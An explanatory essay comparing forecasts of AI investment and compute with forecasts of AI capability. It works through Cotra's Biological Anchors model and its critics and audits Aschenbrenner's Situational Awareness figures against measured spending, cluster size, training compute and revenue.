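# Why forecasts of AI investment and compute proved more reliable than forecasts of AI capability

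## What was forecast, and the steps from money to capability

Forecasts about artificial intelligence cover either its inputs or its results. An input forecast gives a future figure for money, chips or computation. Forecasts of results include capability forecasts, about what AI systems will be able to do on a test or in real work, and impact forecasts, about effects in the world such as revenue, faster research or public worry. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers, financial analysts, contest entrants and company executives published many forecasts of all these kinds with target dates, many of which have now passed.

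People who look back often conclude that forecasts of investment and compute came true or were too low, while forecasts of capability proved less reliable. Some forecasters would expect this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that trends in computing power and investment carry real predictive signal, because hardware economics drives the first and investors with money at stake drive the second. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and grades its own, was most uncertain about what capability a given amount of computation produces. These are judgements about what is hard to forecast, and they don't test the forecasts against what happened. Sarma and colleagues also complain that too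 few forecasts in the field have resolved, meaning that events have settled them under a rule fixed in advance.

### From dollars to training compute

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a representative 200-megawatt data-centre campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that, or $5.5 billion, pays for computing equipment, and the rest pays for the site, buildings and power supply. All of it is capital expenditure, a company's spending on lasting assets.

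How many chips is that? Analysts often size a cluster, a group of chips connected so that they can work on one job, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. One H100 draws 700 watts. The research group Epoch AI, in the guide to its database, *Estimation*, multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate 200 megawatts supports some 145,000 H100s, and the equipment budget comes to roughly $38,000 per chip. That fits the "tens of thousands of dollars each" in Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) of AI chips. (A campus built in 2026 would hold newer chips and so count as more H100 equivalents.)

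Chips running for a time yield training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. Epoch AI's method is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs because of delays in memory and networks. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The example campus, running 145,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, delivers about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI uses the same method to estimate that ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about one sixty-thousandth as much. That estimate is based on 2,500 chip-days on an older chip at an assumed 30% utilisation.

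### From compute to a better model

Models improve through better methods as well as more compute. These better methods, called algorithmic progress, let a developer reach a given result with less compute. A run's effective compute is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose that methods found since 2023 cut the compute needed for some result to a third. The example run then has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023 terms.

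Effective compute cannot be read off an invoice or a power bill, even though it looks like an input. To know whether two methods reach the same result, one must first choose how to measure results. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this about their own forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and add that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A forecast of effective compute therefore already contains some forecast of capability.

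Pretraining loss is one candidate measure of results. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.30; at 1/8, the loss would be 2.08. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as *e* raised to the power of the loss (10 and 8 in these examples). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls progress on this measure key to understanding the arc of advances in AI.

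When researchers hold the method fixed and add compute, loss tends to fall along a regular curve, but it has fallen less regularly over calendar time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published for its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A forecast that extended the first line would have missed the faster decline. It is not possible to tell from the dates alone whether more compute, better methods or better data caused the change.

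### From a better model to useful work

Lower loss usually goes with higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, but not always. This is because developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), tabulates Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), so ranking those two models by loss would have put them in the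 wrong order, even if the loss had been forecast perfectly.

The last step, from scores to useful work, is the hardest to measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, begin from the complaint that nobody quite knows what benchmark scores mean in practice. Their remedy, developed at the testing organisation METR, is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They timed people on a set of software tasks, ran the models on the same set, and fitted for each model the curve

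probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is called its 50% time horizon. For o3, a 2025 model, *h* was about 110 minutes.

This measure is closer to real work than a percentage score, but it still depends on choices such as the required success rate and whose time is measured. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, which would put o3 at perhaps 20 minutes. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so a task's measured length depends on who does it. Models also did worse on messier tasks of equal length, although they improved on those at a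 similar rate.

Direct estimates of usefulness also vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast on average. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and employees of an AI company may well overrate its product. A forecast that AI would double programmers' speed could therefore be judged too high or too low, depending on the estimate used.

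### Three different inputs

In the usual claim, "investment and compute" covers spending, cluster size and the compute used in single training runs. These can diverge, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

Spending is the easiest to check, because listed companies publish it in their accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with projections above $800 billion for 2026. But forecasters use "capital expenditure" to mean different things. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives its fictional company, OpenBrain, $200 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. That figure is the cost of owning all the computing equipment the company then has in use, built up over years. Its compute costs for the year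 are $40 billion. The scenario's global figure of $1 trillion is also an accumulated total, so it isn't comparable with the five companies' annual spending.

Other spending forecasts cover the cost of a single training run, which is smaller still. If the cost of the $8.2 billion campus were spread evenly over four years, 100 days of use would come to about $560 million before electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) similarly counts only the cost of compute for the final training run, and warns that true costs could be several times higher or lower.

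Cluster size is harder to establish than spending, and the world's total stock of chips is a poor proxy for it. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that growth could come from a few very large clusters or many medium-sized ones.

The compute used in single training runs is the least certain of the three. Developers often keep it secret, and Epoch AI's estimates have 90% confidence ranges of a factor of 3 either way when the details are public or need little guesswork, 10 when they are ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests mostly on plausible guesses. GPT-4's training run, probably the most discussed of its time, is in the last group. A big cluster does not imply a big run either, since its owner may use the chips to serve customers, run experiments or train several smaller models.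 The example campus could supply 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, according to Kaplan.

### How to grade a forecast

Suppose someone forecast at the end of 2024 that the largest training run would grow from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and the actual figure was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the run in the example. All these numbers are invented. The forecast was too high by a factor of two, an error that can be expressed in four common ways.

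The actual figure is half the forecast, which means the forecast was a little under four months early. It implied tenfold growth a year, and on that path the largest run would have passed 5 × 10²⁶ in September 2026.

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario with a pace multiplier, which divides actual progress by forecast progress over the same period, so that 1 means on schedule. Forecast progress was 2.0 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and actual progress was 1.7, which gives a pace of 0.85. The pace is only 0.49 if progress is measured in raw FLOP. Lifland and colleagues found that one of their multipliers looked especially low partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level, and they acknowledge that "pace" is a less natural description in that case.

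The fourth way is to score the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast can be posed as a yes-or-no question about whether any training run will reach 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The answer is no, and a near miss gets no credit. A forecaster who had given "yes" 80% would receive a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, of 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the forecaster had instead predicted a run within half an order of magnitude of 10²⁷, or about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷, the same outcome would count as a hit.

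Forecasters tend to state investment and compute in orders of magnitude, and capabilities as events that either happen by a date or don't. Some of the apparent gap in reliability could therefore come from how forecasts are scored. Rules for partial credit also affect measured success rates. The investors who publish the annual State of AI Report have graded 69 of their own predictions, and their success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half.

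### The forecasts

The oldest long-range forecast considered here is the Biological Anchors report of 2020, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, generalists with strong forecasting records answered questions about AI alongside specialists. The best-known scenarios with dates are *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published in 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by the website AI Digest. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey. The newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Financial analysts and company executives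 routinely forecast spending.

| Forecaster | Date | What was forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Biological Anchors | 2020 | Spending on training runs, price of compute, algorithmic progress, arrival of transformative AI | To 2100 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Cost and compute of the largest training runs, benchmark results | 2024 to 2100 |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Investment, cluster size, effective compute, human-level general AI by 2027 | To 2030 |
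| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | Benchmark scores, AI company revenue | End of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Training compute, power, spending, revenue, AI better than people at all tasks | To the end of 2027 |
| Financial analysts and company executives | Repeatedly, 2020–2026 | Capital expenditure; from some executives, capabilities | Mostly one or two years |
| State of AI Report | Yearly from 2018 | About ten yes-or-no predictions on varied subjects | 12 months |
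| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, eighth wave | April–May 2026 | Scale of AI's impact on society, among other questions | To 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers; AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 2027; before 2028 |

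## A long-range model: the Biological Anchors report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called the Biological Anchors report, at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Cotra forecast spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress separately, then combined them into a date, so later readers can check which parts went wrong.

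### How much compute it would take

Cotra began with the training compute that such a system would need if developers used the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so she looked to biology for a sense of scale. Her main anchor was the human brain, which she took to do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed ten times as much for a machine, given how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed to her. Training compute then follows from a formula:

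training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F*, about 10¹⁶, is the FLOP that the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Cotra put it near 3 × 10¹⁴ by assuming roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks. *KP*^α is the number of training examples. She set α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data, and a model of this size needs about 10¹³ examples.

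*H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures finished models. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a research project might wait years. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. With the figures above, an *H* of one second gives 10²⁹ FLOP, and an *H* of 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or about eight hours, gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Her central estimates, which combine whole probability distributions, are about ten times higher.

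She split the brain-based estimate into three ranges of *H* and added three other anchors. She weighted each of the six by her probability that it is the right guide.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Better methods halve the requirement every | Most they can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes in 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
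| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
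| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

In Epoch AI's summary of the model, the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra was open about her uncertainty. Her combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

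### When someone could afford it

The other half of the model concerns the supply of compute. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. She projected that spending would then double every two years, with growth slowing as spending approached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the chance that this spending would buy enough compute to train it, after allowing for better methods that reduce the amount required.

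*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra's best-guess settings give probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median was 2050. She moved it to 2040 in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), with probabilities of about 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

In 2022, Cotra also judged a billion-dollar training run by 2025 less likely than she had before, but raised her forecast of the computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Hadshar lists three reasons for the increase: a newer Nvidia chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used as her reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third.

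### Forecast growth against measured growth

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares the model's yearly growth factors with measured ones. The comparison comes from a review by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. The last column below compounds each gap over five years. The spending figure, for example, is (1.7 ÷ 1.4)⁵, or 2.6.

| Factor | Forecast, per year | Measured, per year | Shortfall after five years |
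|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.6-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4-fold |
| Length of training run | left out (1.0) | 1.5 | 7.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 65-fold |
| Effective compute (product) | 2.4 | 10.7 | about 1,900-fold |

Alexander writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but the factors in the forecast multiply to only 2.4. He seems to have mistakenly used the measured growth in physical compute, which is 3.6 (1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5). Crox's original piece, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), supports the lower figure, although it concerns a later model by Tom Davidson. That model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data.

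Alexander blames algorithmic progress for the error, and it is the largest single source. Because the errors multiply together, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithmic progress accounts for 55% of the shortfall. Nearly half comes from spending, price and run length, the kind of inputs that forecasters supposedly get right.

The comparison mislabels two of its factors, though. Epoch AI divides the annual growth in training compute into growth in the number of chips (1.69-fold), training time (1.53-fold) and speed per chip (1.41-fold). Rounded, these are Alexander's 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4, so his measured "spending" is the number of chips and his "price" is chip speed. Cotra's forecast largely accounted for training time, because she forecast the cost of a whole run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. Chips multiplied by time grew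 2.6-fold a year, which agrees with the 2.5- to 2.6-fold growth in spending that Crox takes from Epoch AI. The two shortfalls of 2.6 and 7.6 are therefore a single error of about 20-fold in her spending forecast.

Did Cotra really make that error? The 1.4 is her rate for the years after 2025, when spending was to double every two years. For the years before, she had it rising from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which is more than twofold a year and close to what happened. If anything she was too high. A comment under *Takeoff speeds update* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, as $400 million. Such estimates are rough, but this one would put her forecast 2.5 times above the actual figure, unless another developer spent more. (The generalists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, known as superforecasters, had expected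 only $35 million for 2024.)

At Cotra's 2020 estimate of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the $1 billion she forecast would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are above 10²⁶ FLOP, so she had the right order of magnitude five years ahead. Some of that was luck, because she overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. Hadshar notes that by 2023 chips already delivered more compute per dollar than even her revised forecast.

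The 1,900-fold figure reflects how quickly the long-run rates fall behind the measured ones, not the size of Cotra's error in 2025. Her forecast of physical compute for that year was roughly right, and almost all of her error was in algorithmic progress. Her long-run spending rate may also prove better than it looks, because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027.

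### Why the algorithmic figure was low

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 program that began the deep-learning boom. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year.

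Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She argued that large groups of researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances on several partly separate problems, including vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that others might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

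If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate without this adjustment, the five-year shortfall in algorithmic progress would have been about 18-fold instead of 65-fold. On a logarithmic scale, most of the error was therefore already in the evidence.

Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. According to later research, measured algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update* pointed out that Hernandez and Brown themselves found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems. Epoch AI's first estimate from a longer record, in December 2022, was a halving time of nine months.

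Even the measured rate of 3.0 is much less certain than a count of chips. *Takeoff speeds update* mentions two problems that bias estimates in opposite directions. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beats older designs at large scale but not at small scale, so comparisons on small models understate its value. Some improvements, however, help only the model they were developed for, not its successors. Critics of Epoch AI's method think it overstates progress, so Crox uses a rate of 1.5-fold a year in a pessimistic scenario.

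### Would better numbers have given a better date?

Alexander argues that Cotra's framework was sound, and that correcting the algorithmic figure alone would have brought her date very close to current expectations. We can test this with a rough calculation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor, which sits near the middle of Cotra's distribution, has a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more.

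If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, it closes the gap in about 31 years, in 2051. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years, which gives 2031. Changing only algorithmic progress to its measured value gives 2036, and changing only the factors for physical compute gives 2037, so the two corrections matter about equally in this simple version.

However, the calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on how much better methods can reduce the compute required. For the medium-horizon anchor, she capped the reduction at a factor of 1,000, which a threefold improvement each year would reach in a little over six years. Alexander doesn't mention that getting a date near 2030 from her model requires raising this cap as well as the rate of improvement.

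Davidson's model gives a second test. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up the research that improves it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The change brought the median forward by ten years, from 2053 to 2043 in Alexander's account. (Crox gives the model's original date as about 2040.)

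Alexander says that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In *Takeoff speeds update*, however, the faster growth in compute and algorithms moves full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut alone would have given 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. His headline date of about 2030 is an average over several scenarios.

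Crox calls this second change more debatable and says the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. The figure is also a judgement about capability, because it depends on how much useful work a given amount of effective compute produces. In Davidson's model, correcting the growth rates closed only about half of the gap, and revising the view of what existing systems could do closed the rest.

### The critics

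The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's Law (the long-running fall in the price of computation) would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, any amount of it will eventually be affordable, even the amount needed to rerun evolution. Alexander replies that this was one background assumption among many, and that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's Law fails.

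But nostalgebraist's side remark, a complaint that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, has held up better. Cotra had written that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component, and nostalgebraist praised her for saying so. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), confirms that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the framework.

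Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. With two more years of data, he expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. I think this explains the 8% probability that the model gave for 2030.

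Cotra spread the compute requirement over 20 orders of magnitude, but she would have assigned more probability to an early date if she had also used a range for the growth rates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander called two of his arguments the most persuasive. One was that the brain's computation doesn't indicate how much a machine needs, because the two work so differently. The other was that AI advances through shifts to new kinds of method, which nobody can express as a steady rate of improvement. Yudkowsky added that such shifts made Cotra's date too late, because if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then.

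In 2026, Alexander answers that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. He also sees no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. The nearest candidate is the arrival in 2024 of models that do much more computation while answering a question, but he thinks its effect is too small to explain an error this large. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the direction.

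A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong disputes both answers. It argues that averaging several estimates removes noise only if the process behind them is sound, and that absurd estimates at both extremes are a reason to distrust the middle, even if they happen to cancel out. On new methods, it counts extra computation when a model answers as the kind of change Yudkowsky described. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still a large advance. One commenter defended Cotra on this point, arguing that extra computation per answer soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it gives a one-off gain and does not change the long-run trend.

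According to the rebuttal, Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. That is fair as far as direction goes, but Yudkowsky claimed only that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, which is much easier to get right than a set of yearly growth rates. Cotra's date also cannot yet be judged, because transformative AI in her sense has not arrived. The case that 2050 was too late rests on newer forecasts, which could be wrong too.

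## Dated scenarios: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

*AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* give figures for particular years, several of which have passed, whereas Cotra's model gave growth rates and a date decades away. Each scenario forecasts both inputs and capabilities, so a difference in reliability between the two kinds of forecast cannot come from comparing good forecasters with bad ones.

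### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extended three trends to the end of 2027. Training compute had been growing roughly threefold a year, and he thought algorithmic progress was contributing a similar gain each year. The third trend was "unhobbling", his name for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or operating a computer. He thought these gains were about as large as the other two but hard to measure on the same scale.

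Situational Awareness gave a best guess that effective compute would grow about 100,000-fold, or five orders of magnitude, between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. It expected two of those orders of magnitude to come from better algorithms, which leaves three for compute. But it called two orders of magnitude of extra compute very likely and three only plausible, so the 100,000-fold estimate depends on the larger of the two clusters it considered, which would cost over $100 billion.

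Aschenbrenner (2024) likened the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argued that another step of about that size could produce models as good as PhDs and other experts. He expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected them to resemble a remote employee who can work alone on a project for weeks.

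In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he converted the compute trend into money and electricity.

| Year | Largest cluster, in H100 equivalents | Cost of that cluster | Its power | World AI investment that year | AI power as a share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
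| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

The first row is GPT-4's cluster, and each later cluster is ten times larger than the one before. The cost is what a company pays to build the cluster, not to rent it for one training run. At constant prices, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner estimated about $1 trillion because he assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computation each year. He expected total investment to grow more slowly, roughly doubling every year, because he thought the largest clusters would take a rising share of the world's chips.

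### Investment kept up, the largest cluster lagged

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of more than $800 billion for five large technology companies in 2026 includes capital expenditure unrelated to AI. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta put between 33% and 55% of their 2024 spending into AI servers, and predicted that the share would rise. That estimate excludes the buildings and power for those servers. If AI accounts for 63% of the projected total, the five companies reach Aschenbrenner's $500 billion without counting xAI, the specialist cloud companies or anyone in China. His investment forecast was about right, and more likely too low than too high.

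Situational Awareness was less accurate about the largest cluster. Nathan Delisle audited the essay's numbers against public data in June 2025, a year after it appeared. Its trend line for that month implied a cluster of about 300,000 H100 equivalents drawing 300 megawatts. Meta and xAI had each connected at least 100,000 chips, which draw about 150 megawatts, and xAI was expanding to 200,000. These clusters were between a third and two-thirds of the forecast size. Delisle attributes the shortfall to the difficulty of networking, cooling and powering so many chips in one place. A lack of chips doesn't explain it, since Meta had planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

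The table's next target is a 1-gigawatt cluster in 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. That would be more than enough capacity for a cluster of that size, but the forecasts are for company-wide totals, so they don't show whether anyone has connected a million H100 equivalents for one job.

### What the audit measured

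For training compute, Delisle turned the trend into a formula and compared individual models with it:

expected compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5*t*) FLOP

Here *t* is the number of years since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ is an estimate of GPT-4's training compute. xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above the line, or 2.5 times the expected figure. Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 orders of magnitude below, or a little over half the expected figure, and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, was 0.76 below. Delisle concluded that the trend remained plausible.

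Every target doubles if the trend line starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Aschenbrenner's own cluster table also starts in that year. With this starting date, Grok 3 is only slightly ahead of schedule, and Claude Opus 4 falls to less than a third of the expected figure.

Delisle's check on algorithmic progress is weaker. He collected published improvements since GPT-4 and gave each a cautious and an optimistic multiplier: 1.5 to 2 for better training procedures, 2 to 3 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, and 1.2 to 1.8 for better data. Multiplied together, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.6 to 11. He spread this over 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But GPT-4 had been out for 27 months, and over that period the same multipliers give about 0.25 to 0.46 a year, below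 the forecast. Epoch AI's measured rate of threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, is better evidence that the assumption held, though Aschenbrenner had taken his figure from earlier Epoch AI work.

For unhobbling, Delisle estimated 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9. He reached part of this estimate by treating a ratio of test scores as a ratio of compute. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, he recorded a 4.5-fold gain, but 4.5 times the training compute might not have had the same effect. Delisle describes this part of the audit as heuristic.

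He also checked one impact forecast, for revenue. Aschenbrenner had extrapolated from OpenAI's early sales, which were doubling every six months, to about $10 billion a year by early 2025 and $100 billion at one of the large technology companies by mid-2026. Microsoft reported $13 billion of annualised AI revenue in January 2025. OpenAI reached $10 billion in June 2025, some months late, and about $20 billion by the end of the year, so its revenue was growing at the forecast rate from a later start.

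In spring 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was about $20 billion, according to two scorecards for which language models did much of the research. The highest estimate for any company was $60 billion. If revenue kept doubling every six months, the $100 billion forecast would be too early by a month or two on the highest estimate and by most of a year on OpenAI's figure. Aschenbrenner himself called the extrapolation very naive.

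Delisle said he did not examine whether capabilities had kept pace, so his conclusion that the essay was broadly on track applies only to its forecasts of inputs.

### Aschenbrenner on capability

Only one of Aschenbrenner's capability forecasts has a clear test. GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, was among the hardest tests available when he wrote. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and specialists about 80%, and he expected models to master the benchmark within "the next generation or two." He was right, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

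The forecast about college graduates in *Situational Awareness* is too vague to grade. Models outscored most graduates on written exams well before 2026. Whether they outpace graduates in a job depends on the job and on how much supervision they get, and *Situational Awareness* specifies neither.

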